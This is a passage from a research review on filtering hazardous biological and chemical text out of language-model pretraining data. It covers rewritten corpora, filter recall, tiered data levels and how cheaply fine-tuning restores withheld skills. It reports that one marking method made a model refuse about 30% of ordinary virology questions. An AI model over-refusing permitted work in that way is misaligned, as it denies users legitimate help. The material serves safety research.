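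All these checks started from a known question, an advantage that a hazard filter lacks when its developer has no hazardous examples to compare documents with. The developer could search with the WMDP questions instead, but would find only documents that answer questions someone had already thought to ask.

### How much text machines now rewrite

*BeyondWeb* (2025) describes research organisations using substantial computation to build ever larger collections of rewritten text. The company DatologyAI produced about 6.5 trillion tokens of rewritten text while preparing a 20-trillion-token training mix, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). NVIDIA gained 2.1 trillion tokens for Nemotron 3 Nano by rewriting medium-quality web pages.

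Developers also reuse text that other companies have rewritten. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of which came from NVIDIA's public Nemotron collection, a mix of rewritten and ordinary pages. A hazardous document that NVIDIA's filters missed could therefore end up in another company's training data.

Rewriting training text with a language model pushes it towards a few styles. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) describes prompts for Wikipedia-like prose and for questions and answers. The developers of ELMOD, a small German model, asked for text in the style of expert textbooks, children's textbooks or blog posts. Rewriting reduced their source text from 84 billion tokens to 73 billion, and *From Data to Device* (2026) suggests that the rewriting model dropped repetitive and colloquial material.

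Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, rewrote FineWeb pages as maths problems, question-and-answer pages, tables and tutorials. Their dataset, FinePhrase, has 1.35 billion documents. They did not filter by topic, so any hazardous subjects in FineWeb probably carried over, but some detail may have been lost. The model that did the rewriting has only 1.7 billion parameters, and in a sample of its maths problems, only 68% had complete solutions.

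Niklaus and colleagues also checked for benchmark questions by word overlap, and found 735 contaminated documents per billion tokens in the rewritten text, compared with 841 in the source. They take this as evidence that leaked questions do not explain their good results. But a word-overlap check can miss a question that is still present in reworded form, so the lower count is weak evidence.

### Filtering before rewriting, after it, or both

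No published experiment seems to compare these options for hazardous text, but a simple calculation suggests that filtering before rewriting is better. Suppose the developer plans to rewrite every document in the earlier corpus in four formats. Filtering first with 95% recall removes 380 of the 400 hazardous documents and prevents 1,520 rewrites of them. If the rewriting model preserves hazardous content, the 20 missed documents and their 80 rewrites leave 100 hazardous documents in the corpus.

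A second filter after rewriting could catch some of these. The new versions have a more uniform style, closer to the machine-written examples that many classifiers train on. Hazardous text may also make up a larger share of each new version. In the earlier example of loss comparison, the page with a short hazardous passage scored 0.04. If rewriting cut the page from 5,000 tokens to 1,000 and kept the passage intact, the score would rise to 0.2, above the harmless chemistry page's 0.1. If the rewriting model dropped the passage, the new version would be harmless, but the original would still be in the corpus.

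The second filter is most useful if the developer records which source each version came from. If it caught each hazardous version half the time, independently of the others, it would flag at least one of the four versions for 94% of the missed documents, and the developer could delete the source and all its versions. But the versions share content, so the filter would often miss all four. False alarms also accumulate, so with a 1% false-positive rate for each version, the developer could lose nearly 4% of harmless source documents.

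Filtering both before and after rewriting therefore looks best for developers who rewrite the text themselves. Developers who download a rewritten corpus can only filter it afterwards, and they can trace a flagged document to its source only if the publisher kept a record.

### Defences and what they gain

Multilingual embeddings produced the largest measured gain, raising F1 on Chinese translations from at most 0.18 to at least 0.94 in tests by Yang and colleagues. They failed on reworded history questions, which is a reason to run them alongside English embeddings and flag whatever either one detects, although this produces more false alarms.

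The compute required depends on the size of the embedding model. Spiesberger and colleagues used one with 8 billion parameters, which took about two days on eight GPUs to process 260 gigabytes of text. At that rate, the 500 billion tokens O'Brien and colleagues used for pretraining, roughly two terabytes, would take about 120 GPU-days, nearly a fifth of the GPU time they needed to train one of their models. Running the embedding model only on documents flagged by a blocklist would take far less compute, but it could not recover anything the blocklist missed.

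Another defence is to score a plain summary of each document, which would remove much of the variation in style. No one seems to have measured how much this helps with hazardous text. At the speed Niklaus and colleagues achieved, producing one short rewrite of each of 400 million documents would take about 4,400 GPU-hours, or more than a quarter of that same training run. A summary may also leave out the hazardous passage, particularly one that is a small part of a long page.

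Training the classifier on rewritten examples takes fewer resources. O'Brien and colleagues did this, but they used the same styles in the training and test data, so their test scores don't measure how well the classifier would do on a style it wasn't trained on. They did keep all versions of a paper together in either the training or the test data, so the classifier couldn't score well by recognising a paper it had been trained on in another form.

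To measure the effect of an unfamiliar style, a developer could leave every lecture transcript out of training and then test on lecture transcripts. The drop in recall would give a rough estimate of the drop to expect with other unanticipated styles. The same test should cover different rewriting models, because a classifier could learn each model's recurring patterns instead of the content. For example, Niklaus and colleagues collected 10,000 maths problems written by the language model Qwen 3, and 7,619 of them began with the same word.

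## Dual-use text in expert judgement and in filters in use

A detector that recognised the same content in any wording would still need a rule for deciding which content is hazardous. For much of biology and chemistry, the text alone isn't enough to decide.

### Why a document may have no fixed label

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) point out in *Mark, Don't Erase* that the facts used to develop vaccines also make it easier to create biological threats. The same virology paper can serve both purposes, and no one can tell from its wording which one a reader has in mind.

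Lee and colleagues also examined how similarly a language model represents the two kinds of knowledge. They recorded the model's internal activity on WMDP's biology questions and on ordinary virology questions from the MMLU exam benchmark, then reduced each recording from 5,120 dimensions to two. About 43% of the ordinary questions fell within the region that held 90% of the WMDP questions. The two sets may be easier to separate in the dimensions left out.

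Whether a document materially helps someone also depends on what that person already knows. A specialist learns nothing new from a textbook chapter, and a beginner may be unable to follow a specialist's protocol. Circumstances can also affect whether data should be restricted. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting access to some pathogen data, but lifting the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a major outbreak, because researchers would then need to share the same data quickly.

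Documents can also be harmless separately and hazardous together. Let h(D) be the help that a corpus D gives to someone planning mass harm. A further document x adds

h(D ∪ {x}) − h(D),

which depends on what D already contains. Suppose a procedure has three steps, and 1,000 harmless documents describe each step without mentioning the other two. No single document is hazardous, so a filter that scores them one at a time keeps all 3,000. To break the combination, the developer would have to delete all 1,000 documents about one of the steps.

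It is unclear how readily models combine such pieces. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from benign data that a filter has approved. There is a hint from biology that they might. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that laboratory measurements of what viruses do are especially important for dangerous capabilities, but they acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone.

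### How far experts agree

For *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 prompts to test which biology questions a language model refuses. Each prompt had to win consensus approval after three rounds of expert review. This keeps the test clean, but it excludes any prompt on which the reviewers could not agree, so the test cannot show how often experts would disagree about ordinary documents. Marshall and colleagues describe the boundary between high-risk and acceptable knowledge as currently a gradient rather than a solid line.

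Agreement rates are available for milder kinds of harm. For harmful web pages, agreement between Mendu and colleagues' two annotators was 0.77 after correction for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 web sentences. The students made the same decision 85% of the time, but their agreement was only 0.46 after the same correction.

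The 85% agreement overstates how well the two students agreed on what to remove, because most of the sentences were easy to keep. If the students removed about equally many, the figures imply that each would remove about 17% of the sentences. They would both remove the same 9% and disagree on another 15%. A filter that copied one student's decisions exactly would therefore have a recall of about 55% when measured against the other's.

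Filters for dual-use text face the same limit, since measured recall is only as meaningful as the labels behind it. But the size of the limit could be quite different, because the students were not experts and the sample deliberately over-represented sentences on which automated systems disagreed. Specialists might agree more often about a virology paper because they understand it, or less often because they have to guess how someone might misuse it.

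Experts who agree on the facts may still want different labels. Let p be the chance that keeping a document leads to mass harm, H the size of that harm and B the benefit lost by deleting the document. Deleting it is worthwhile if

pH > B, or p > B/H.

Two experts who both put p at one in ten million can still disagree about whether to delete a document, and more training in virology would not resolve the disagreement. An expert who thinks the harm would be a billion times as large as the lost benefit will delete it, while one who thinks the harm would be a million times as large will keep it.

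### Sorting text and data into tiers

A developer can replace the single label with several levels of risk. Marshall and colleagues divide their prompts into three sets. The *Catastrophe Avoidance* set has 249 prompts on a very narrow range of topics that developers should exclude from training data and refuse to discuss with general users. The second set has 149 prompts about dual-use research that verified scientists should be able to ask about. The third has 144 biology questions that a model should never refuse to discuss, including some that sound risky but ask only for benign or widely known information.

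These prompts are questions, so a filter developer could use them only as substitutes for documents. The last set is still helpful because it contains hard benign examples of the kind missing from the synthetic tests of Anthropic's nuclear classifier. The dual-use set poses a problem for pretraining, since a single model either learns from a document or does not. A developer could train one model without the dual-use documents, then train a copy of it further on them and offer that copy only to verified scientists.

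Bloomfield and colleagues propose five *Biosecurity Data Levels* (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from the data.

| Level | What a model could learn |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; this covers the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants |
| BDL-2 | Hazardous properties of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals |
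| BDL-3 | Hazardous properties of viruses likely to infect people |
| BDL-4 | Ways in which variants of potential pandemic viruses are more dangerous than the known forms |

BDL-0 data would stay unrestricted, and controls would tighten with each higher level. The proposal covers newly created data that is not yet generally available, so it would not apply to text already on the web.

The evidence for sorting data this way comes from models of biological sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3, a protein model, noticeably reduced its performance on virus-related benchmarks. Evo 2, a genome model, did poorly on tasks about human viruses after its developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. When researchers later fine-tuned Evo 2 on human viruses, it became better at predicting human viruses it had not seen. Bloomfield and colleagues call their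 examples for each level preliminary and want further experiments to test how much each type of data contributes.

Such levels would be harder to apply to web pages. A file of viral sequences usually has a recognisable format and the name of a virus, whereas a web page may mix several subjects and have nothing to indicate its level. A text filter would still need a classifier to assign the levels, but the developer could then set a low threshold for the most dangerous level and a higher one for the others.

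### What developers disclose about their filters

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open-weight models, reports that the company filtered out "certain harmful data" about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), a paper on the same models, adds that OpenAI reused the filters from its earlier model GPT-4o and roughly halved several biology-related datasets.

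These passages give the origin of the filters but not how they work, what threshold they use, or an estimate of how much hazardous content they miss. Cutting a dataset in half does not require detecting hazardous content. A random cut would remove hazardous and benign documents at the same rate, leaving about half of the hazardous ones.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that a 2025 test found one implementation of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, even though filtering had worked in other models. The paper suggests that success may depend on the details of the implementation.

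Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. For safety, the company removed duplicates, sexual content and personal information from the pretraining corpus. The report describes the method only as automated filtering and gives no thresholds or miss rates for it. The company plans to use tailored detection of individual harms on future training data.

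Reflection rates Beam's biological and chemical weapons risks as "Limited", meaning the model does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. Because this standard is relative, a new model can meet it without any weapons filter if other developers have already released models with the same dangerous knowledge.

Academic and non-profit researchers have published more. O'Brien and colleagues report how they built their blocklist, what share of the corpus it flagged and how many of their test documents it caught. They do not know how many hazardous documents remained in the corpus, but outsiders can at least see what they tested.

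A company has a good reason to keep some details private, because a published list of terms would show people which words to avoid. That reason does not apply to the share of documents flagged or to recall on planted documents, because neither figure would help anyone disguise a text.

According to the GovAI review, besides filtering, developers monitor a model's use, control who has access, test it before deployment and change its behaviour through post-training. A company that runs a model on its own servers may reasonably tolerate some hazardous text that the filter misses, because monitoring could still catch a user who asks for it. Nobody monitors downloaded copies of gpt-oss or Beam, so misses matter more for those models.

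### What audits find among flagged text

Outside audits have examined filters for toxic and sexual content, which are easier to study than weapons filters because their lists and classifiers are public. Mendu and colleagues separated *toxic* pages, which promote or enable harm, from *topical* ones, which discuss it for purposes such as news, education or treatment. Topical pages made up 3.4% to 10.6% of the web collections they studied, and toxic pages made up 2.1% to 4.1%. A filter that could not tell the two apart might delete more useful discussion than harmful text. They give the example of an article on suicide prevention that a keyword filter flags because it contains "self-harm".

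Stranisci and colleagues tested four pretraining filters on sentences that mentioned gender or regional origin, taken from 102,727 English web documents. Two filters were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary, and the other two were toxicity classifiers. Students would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they read.

This is strong evidence that the filters often remove text because of the words it contains, regardless of how the author uses them. It does not show that 88.5% of everything they remove is harmless. The sample over-represented disputed cases and consisted of sentences about identity, where filters of this kind have a record of mistakes. The students also judged single sentences, while many filters delete whole documents.

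The mistakes affected some groups more than others. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list of sexual vocabulary matched 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The same list matched 99.3% of the flagged sentences about Central Americans, while one of the toxicity classifiers flagged 0.4% of them. These percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they do not show how likely an average sentence about each group is to be removed.

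The audit also included three guardrails, which are models that screen conversations for harmful content after training. Two of them agreed fairly well, at 0.60 on the chance-corrected scale. The third, Llama Guard, agreed with them at only 0.34 and 0.30. Stranisci and colleagues attribute this to its different definition of harm, which comes from Meta's usage policy and gives a lot of weight to privacy and intellectual property. Automated systems thus have the same labelling problem, because each applies its developer's definition of harm.

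The guardrails also checked 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged. Llama Guard classed some as unsafe, and 6.7% of those as about indiscriminate weapons. The four filters missed these weapons sentences because none was designed to find such content. The guardrails' flags are also weak evidence of real hazards, because the students would have kept 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

A weapons filter would make different mistakes, probably concentrated in virology, toxicology and arms control. The audits covered English text, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the internet's many languages and cultural bias in moderation among the reasons filtering is difficult.

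### Removing a whole field or only its most dangerous part

A developer can avoid many difficult labelling decisions by removing an entire category of data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls filtering the preferred safeguard for biological models, citing Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3. The developers of both models excluded large groups of viruses, so nobody had to judge whether a particular sequence was dangerous. The exclusions also make the models worse at tasks involving those viruses, including tasks that would help vaccine researchers.

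*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives another reason to filter broadly. In the studies it reviews, filtering out a whole area of science or engineering produced more durable safeguards, while filtering out niche scientific topics did not. This may be because a model can reconstruct a narrow topic from the rest of the field, although the classifiers in those studies may also have missed too much.

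O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did little harm to language models' performance on most benchmarks, and Anthropic found no significant drop in chemistry and biology scores. But these tests are mostly exam questions, which may not detect the loss of knowledge that only working virologists use.

Marshall and colleagues favour narrow removal. They argue that only a tiny fraction of biology could contribute to a catastrophe and that the rest should remain accessible. Narrow removal would preserve far more science, but it needs a classifier that can find that fraction among very similar papers. It also assumes that removing the fraction is enough to remove the model's ability, which the results for niche topics cast doubt on.

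### Marking hazardous sentences

Lee and colleagues propose keeping the hazardous text and marking it. Their method, *Token Inoculation*, places a special token before each hazardous sentence during a further round of pretraining. The token links the hazardous knowledge to a particular context, which the provider leaves out when it serves the model.

To choose the sentences, Lee and colleagues started with two groups of keywords, one for manipulation and one for clinical subjects. They averaged the embeddings of the sentences that matched each group, giving the vectors μ₁ and μ₂. The hazard score of a sentence with embedding e is

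cos(e, μ₁ − μ₂),

so a sentence scores high if it is closer in direction to the manipulation group than to the clinical one. They marked every sentence with a score above 0.15, which was 40.5% of a collection of biology texts that accompanies WMDP.

In a second stage, they fine-tuned the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, each shown once with a refusal and once with the special token followed by the hazardous answer. This teaches the model to refuse unless the token is present.

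The table gives results for the main model, Qwen2.5-14B. Refusals count as wrong answers, so WMDP accuracy can fall below the 25% expected from guessing. RMU is the unlearning method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP.

| Method | WMDP biology, correct | MMLU, correct | Ordinary virology refused, no answer options |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | 0% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 30.1% |
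| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% | 48.2% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0% |

Training on the hazardous answers as well as the refusals made the model much better at telling the two kinds of question apart, but it still refused almost a third of the ordinary virology questions when it had to write its own answers. The RMU model refused none of them but answered fewer correctly (24.7%, compared with 29.5% for Token Inoculation).

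The RMU model gave mostly wrong answers to the hazardous questions, but 13.8% of its responses contained details that at least one of three language models classified as usable for harm. The share was 6.9% for the Token Inoculation model. A low WMDP score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model's answers are harmless.

Token Inoculation retained 93% of the main model's MMLU score but only 78% of Llama 3.1-8B's. Llama's WMDP accuracy also remained higher than the main model's, at 30.2%. The method had the best combined score for safety and usefulness on all five models tested, but it was compared with unlearning and refusal methods, so the results do not show whether marking sentences works better than deleting them.

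Lee and colleagues believe that a model needs to know hazardous material to refuse precisely. To test this, they varied the share of correct hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100%. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only the hazardous questions, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. If this holds more generally, a filter that removes this knowledge could make a model's refusals less precise.

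Marking makes false alarms less harmful, because the model still learns from a benign sentence that is marked. A developer could therefore use a lower threshold than for deletion, although Lee and colleagues warn that marking too much makes the model refuse harmless subjects too. Misses are as serious as with deletion, because the model learns an unmarked hazardous sentence as ordinary text. The experiment started from a collection devoted to sensitive biology, so it did not test whether keywords could find one hazardous document in a million.

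The method works only if the provider keeps control of the model. Typing the token into a question did not unlock the hazardous answers, and the refusal rate rose slightly, from 86.3% to 88.8%. But Lee and colleagues exclude attackers who have the model's parameters and could still recover the knowledge, so marking cannot replace filtering in open-weight models.

### The same tools in a censor's hands

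A method for removing weapons knowledge can also remove political knowledge. The essay *Position* describes pretraining filters as the deepest form of control over a model, but also the most demanding, because only organisations with a great deal of money and expertise can train a model from scratch. Keyword filters can remove particular facts or events, and filters based on language models can remove more abstract ideas and viewpoints.

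The essay cites a 2024 Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies remove "problematic" information from training data and compile keywords that conflict with "core socialist values". It also describes a "mainstream values corpus" that the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, developed for training local models. Western models have also shown signs of self-censorship when users write in Simplified Chinese, because much of the public text in that script has already passed through state control.

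The essay recommends competition between models, better auditing, public education and more thought from researchers about misuse, without calling for an end to safety research. It defines misuse as control that violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users. A filter limited to instructions for mass-casualty weapons would not obviously meet that definition.

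Methods for finding rare text without examples probably give censors little help, since banned political writing is easy to collect and label. The objection is stronger when it concerns secrecy, because if a company discloses only that it removed "harmful data", outsiders cannot check whether that category has grown to include political criticism. Publishing the definition of harm and letting independent auditors read samples of the removed text would make this easier to detect, though it would also give the auditors access to hazardous documents.

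## Training experiments on what missed documents teach a model

The usual way to measure how much a model learns from missed documents is to remove some of the documents on a subject from the corpus, train a model on the rest and test what it has learned about that subject. A developer couldn't work this out from even an exact count of the missed documents.

### A filter built from labelled papers

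O'Brien and colleagues had labelled examples, which most weapons filters lack. The examples came from Li and colleagues, who had assembled 24,453 scientific papers on the areas of biology that their WMDP benchmark covers, including papers used to write its questions, and 66,360 papers on general biology. The smaller set is only a substitute for dangerous documents, but experts chose its papers, and there were enough to train and test a classifier.

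O'Brien and colleagues drew the 6,178 terms of their blocklist from these papers. They kept a term only if a language model judged it relevant to biological risk on its own and the target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. The classifier, trained on about 198,000 documents, rechecked documents containing two or more of the terms. It scored long documents in chunks and flagged a document if any chunk's score exceeded the threshold.

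On a second, broader test set, the blocklist again had 98% recall, with a precision of 44%. The recall figure is partly circular because the test set included 1,027 web pages that O'Brien and colleagues had drawn from those the blocklist had already flagged, and that a language model had labelled as on target. Including these pages raised recall from 98.02% to 98.21%, exactly as 1,027 guaranteed hits would. The other positives were papers like the ones that supplied the blocklist's terms, or rewritten versions of them. The test therefore does not measure how well the blocklist catches web pages that cover the same subjects without using those terms.

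O'Brien and colleagues trained models on about 410 million web documents, then on a smaller final mix with more scientific text. Filtering with a blocklist alone removed 8.42% of the web documents and 9.36% of the final mix. Adding a classifier reduced the share removed from the final mix to 4.96%.

The table's multiple-choice column leaves out 405 WMDP questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. For the next column, the model scored each option separately, and the one with the highest probability counted as its answer. Guessing gives 25% in both columns.

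| Filter on web documents | Filter on final mix | WMDP biology, multiple choice | WMDP biology, options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist | Blocklist and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
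| Blocklist and classifier | Blocklist | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but when the options were visible, they kept half to two thirds of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. To test whether the filtered models did worse because they had seen fewer exam questions, O'Brien and colleagues trained one filtered and one unfiltered model on almost 99,000 more multiple-choice items. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

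The classifier returned nearly half of the blocklisted documents to the final mix, with no consistent effect on the WMDP scores. Most of those documents apparently taught the model little that WMDP tests. Testing a model trained with a much looser filter would have shown more about the effect of missed documents. O'Brien and colleagues trained such a model, with the classifier's threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.0105, which removed only 0.94% of the web documents, but they do not list it among the models they tested.

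The benchmark may also be too insensitive to measure how much a filter misses. The unfiltered model scored only 36% with the options hidden, so a filter that misses 2% of the target documents and one that misses 10% could both bring the score down to chance. Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to what the filter missed. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on machine-written papers full of false biology, hoping to replace any remaining knowledge, the models' WMDP scores often rose. They suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit weaknesses in the questions.

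Finally, they fine-tuned the models on the target papers. Filtering held up more than ten times longer than the best methods applied after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those methods, but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues still don't regard 10,000 steps as a high barrier, because anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the scarcity of high-quality hazardous text to be a bigger obstacle.

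### What a model learns from the remaining fraction

These experiments compare filters that each missed an unknown number of target documents. In the preprint *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) controlled the missing share directly. They trained models on chess games written as sequences of moves and withheld training signal for one skill, getting out of check. The models still read every move, but only a fraction f of the replies to check counted towards the training loss. They measured the skill as the probability a model gave to legal escapes, divided by the total probability it gave to legal escapes and moves that left the king in check.

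If a filter's misses are a random sample of the documents on a subject, f corresponds to its false-negative rate.

The derivation assumes that a model's prediction is a weighted average of what the skill's own examples teach and what the rest of the corpus teaches. The skill's own examples never show a king-unsafe move, so all the probability on such moves comes from the rest of the corpus. It follows that the odds of a legal escape lie on a straight line between those of a model that had every example and those of a model that had none:

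odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0).

Let τ be what the rest of the corpus teaches, in units of what the skill's own examples add, so that odds(0)/odds(1) = τ/(1 + τ). Dividing by odds(1) and taking logarithms gives

ln odds(f) − ln odds(1) = ln((f + τ)/(1 + τ)).

The comparison is between models that predict everything else equally well. In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 early in training to about 0.015 late in training.

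With τ = 0.015 and f = 0.03, the log odds change by ln(0.045/1.015) = −3.12, so the odds fall to about 1/23 of their full value. If f is 0, the log odds change by ln(0.015/1.015) = −4.21, and the odds fall to about 1/68 of their full value. The table applies the formula to a position where a fully trained model gives legal escapes a probability of 90%.

| Share of examples left, f | Equivalent recall | Change in log odds | Probability of a legal escape |
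|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0% | 0 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 80% | −1.55 | 66% |
| 0.05 | 95% | −2.75 | 37% |
| 0.03 | 97% | −3.12 | 29% |
| 0.01 | 99% | −3.70 | 18% |
| 0 | 100% | −4.21 | 12% |

Removing four fifths of the examples has surprisingly little effect, and the model keeps some skill even when all of them are removed. The gains are steepest at high recall, where going from 95% to 99% halves the probability. This fits Rathi and Radford's finding that a few wrong labels harm a filter most when it was making few mistakes.

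The formula describes a single position, and the average effect is smaller over many positions that vary widely in difficulty. In a chess model with 64 million parameters, keeping 3% of the examples lowered the pooled log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 90% to 58%.

The formula predicted the results of 15 small chess models with a typical error of 0.04 in log odds, with τ measured from models that had all or none of the examples and nothing else fitted. It also worked fairly well for capital cities in a web-text model with 7 billion parameters, where the error was 0.14, compared with 0.61 when τ was ignored. The errors were larger for five other skills from the board game Othello, molecular notation and web text (0.26 to 0.80), and for a bracket-matching skill (1.7). Marosi and Antal could describe these six skills much better by fitting the parameters to each one.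 The formula's general shape therefore seems more trustworthy than any prediction for a new subject.

### Astronomy, Rust and Chinese

Marosi and Antal also filtered whole documents out of ordinary web text. They chose three subjects that are easy to label: astronomy, the programming language Rust, and Chinese. These made up 0.53%, 0.22% and 0.15% of the text, so each was over a thousand times more common than hazardous content that makes up one millionth of a corpus.

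A simple word-based classifier had difficulty removing every document on a subject. By lowering its threshold, Marosi and Antal could reduce astronomy to 10% of its original amount, Rust to 3% and Chinese to 1%. To remove more, they had to delete documents using the reference labels that defined the subjects, which a developer looking for weapons text does not have. The astronomy result is discouraging because astronomy has a distinctive vocabulary and unlimited training examples.

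In a pair of models with a billion parameters, filtering each subject to 3% delayed the learning of Rust by 0.97 nats (a unit of prediction loss), astronomy by 0.62 and Chinese by 0.29. The delay is the extra improvement on other text that a filtered model needs to reach the same skill.

The largest test removed 97% of the Rust from the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model. The filtered model predicted Rust-specific terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model that was equally good at other text. When the models wrote Rust functions, 18% of the filtered model's attempts compiled, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. A filter with 97% recall therefore made the model much worse at Rust but didn't eliminate its ability. Some of the remaining ability probably came from other programming languages.

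### How cheaply withheld skills return

Filtering delays learning a skill, but general training also prepares a model to acquire it. When Marosi and Antal restored the missing signal to their most advanced chess models, the models reached the target level with at most 0.10–0.78% of the tokens that a new model needs. The figure was 3.1–7.5% when it included a short preparatory run before the signal was restored.

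A model that predicts chess well might learn anything faster. To test this, a control experiment taught the same models a scrambled rule, which replaced each correct escape with a different move according to a fixed code. New models learned the real and scrambled rules equally fast, but models that already knew chess needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn the scrambled rule as the real one. Their advantage was therefore mostly specific to real chess.

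In another experiment, some models trained only on games without checks. At the first check of a new game, they ranked the move actually played first among the legal replies in 65–68% of cases, against 68–71% for models with full training. Perfect filtering therefore left the models nearly as good at choosing the best legal reply, but they had not learned that they had to respond to the check.

The 7-billion-parameter model also learned Rust quickly once it trained on unfiltered text. It closed half of its gap in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the tokens the unfiltered model had originally needed to reach that accuracy, and nine tenths of the gap with 13%. Of 12 smaller models, each trained without one of the three subjects, 11 closed half the gap with 1.9–7.5% of the usual amount of text on the subject.

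This recovery takes even less training when the filter misses some documents. Chess models whose training data still contained 3% of the check examples needed only a quarter as much further training as models whose data contained none. This is the most direct measurement of how misses affect durability, although it comes from two small models.

Filtering still has an advantage over unlearning in these experiments. Chess models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as models that had learned and then lost it, although both started from the same level of performance.

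### Why chess may mislead

The rules of chess are closely connected, so a model can learn a lot about escaping check from ordinary moves. When Marosi and Antal also withheld training on related positions, where a careless move would expose the king, the estimated τ fell by 63%. Hazardous knowledge probably varies in how much of it a model can learn from related material. A model may learn most of the reasoning behind a procedure from general biology, but not an arbitrary quantity or a result that only one laboratory has published. For details like these, τ could be close to zero.

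The number of examples also differs greatly. About 7% of chess positions have the king in check, so in a training run of 600 million moves, 3% of those positions is about 1.3 million examples. In the earlier corpus with 400 hazardous documents, 3% is 12 documents. A formula based on average frequencies may not work with so few examples.

The chess experiment also withheld replies at random, whereas a real filter tends to miss whole kinds of document. Another chess result suggests that this difference matters. Training a model on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked, raised the probability of legal moves in other knight checks from 57% to 90%. The probability of legal moves fell slightly, from 39% to 35%, in positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

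### How many exposures, and whether share matters

The same result gives a rough count of exposures. About 3,000 examples were enough to teach one kind of reply to a model that already knew chess well. For molecular notation, the probability of correctly closing a ring of atoms rose from 0.0004 to 0.36 with a similar number of examples, if the batch size Marosi and Antal report applies to that run. Both rules fit into a large body of related knowledge.

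Isolated facts took much longer to learn. A 7-billion-parameter model needed about 1.7 billion tokens of web text before it gave the right capital city an average probability of 20%. Capitals appear on web pages far more often than a detail found in 20 out of 400 million documents. A model of this size might learn very little from training on those 20 documents once. A larger model, or one trained on many copies, could learn more.

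The Rust experiment suggests that documents' share of the training text matters more than their number. By the end of filtered training, the model had been trained on about 259,000 tokens of Rust, spread over 3.9 billion tokens of text, and it predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy. It then closed half the gap after 9.4 million tokens of unfiltered text, which would have contained Rust at its normal frequency, or only about 21,000 tokens (roughly 20 web pages).

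One explanation is that the model had learned more Rust than its outputs showed. When Rust terms are rare in the training text, a model predicts better by giving them low probability, and it can raise that probability quickly when they become common. The ability to write working code took longer to recover, with the share of attempts that compiled rising from 18% to 37% over 500 million tokens, which would have contained about 1.1 million tokens of Rust. If this explanation is right, missed documents may matter more in a final training stage with a lot of specialist text, where they are less diluted.

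A further chess experiment suggests that the effect depends on the total weight of the examples rather than on how many different ones there are. Giving every check position a tenth of its normal weight had almost the same effect as keeping a tenth of the positions at full weight. But a tenth of the positions is still millions of examples, which leaves plenty of variety. None of these experiments ran the more decisive test, which would fix the number of hazardous documents at 20 and make the rest of the corpus ten times larger.

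### Near-perfect removal in protein models

Protein databases record which organism each sequence comes from, so researchers can remove viral proteins without needing to recognise them. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* used these records to test filtering that misses very few viral proteins. The team, which included researchers from the UK government's AI Security Institute, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives.

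Filtering viral proteins out of the training data reduced what the models learned about them, and the reduction was greater in larger models. One test compared the models' predictions about mutations in viral proteins with laboratory measurements. The rank correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest model to the largest without filtering, but by only 0.071 with filtering. For non-viral proteins, the two gains were almost identical.

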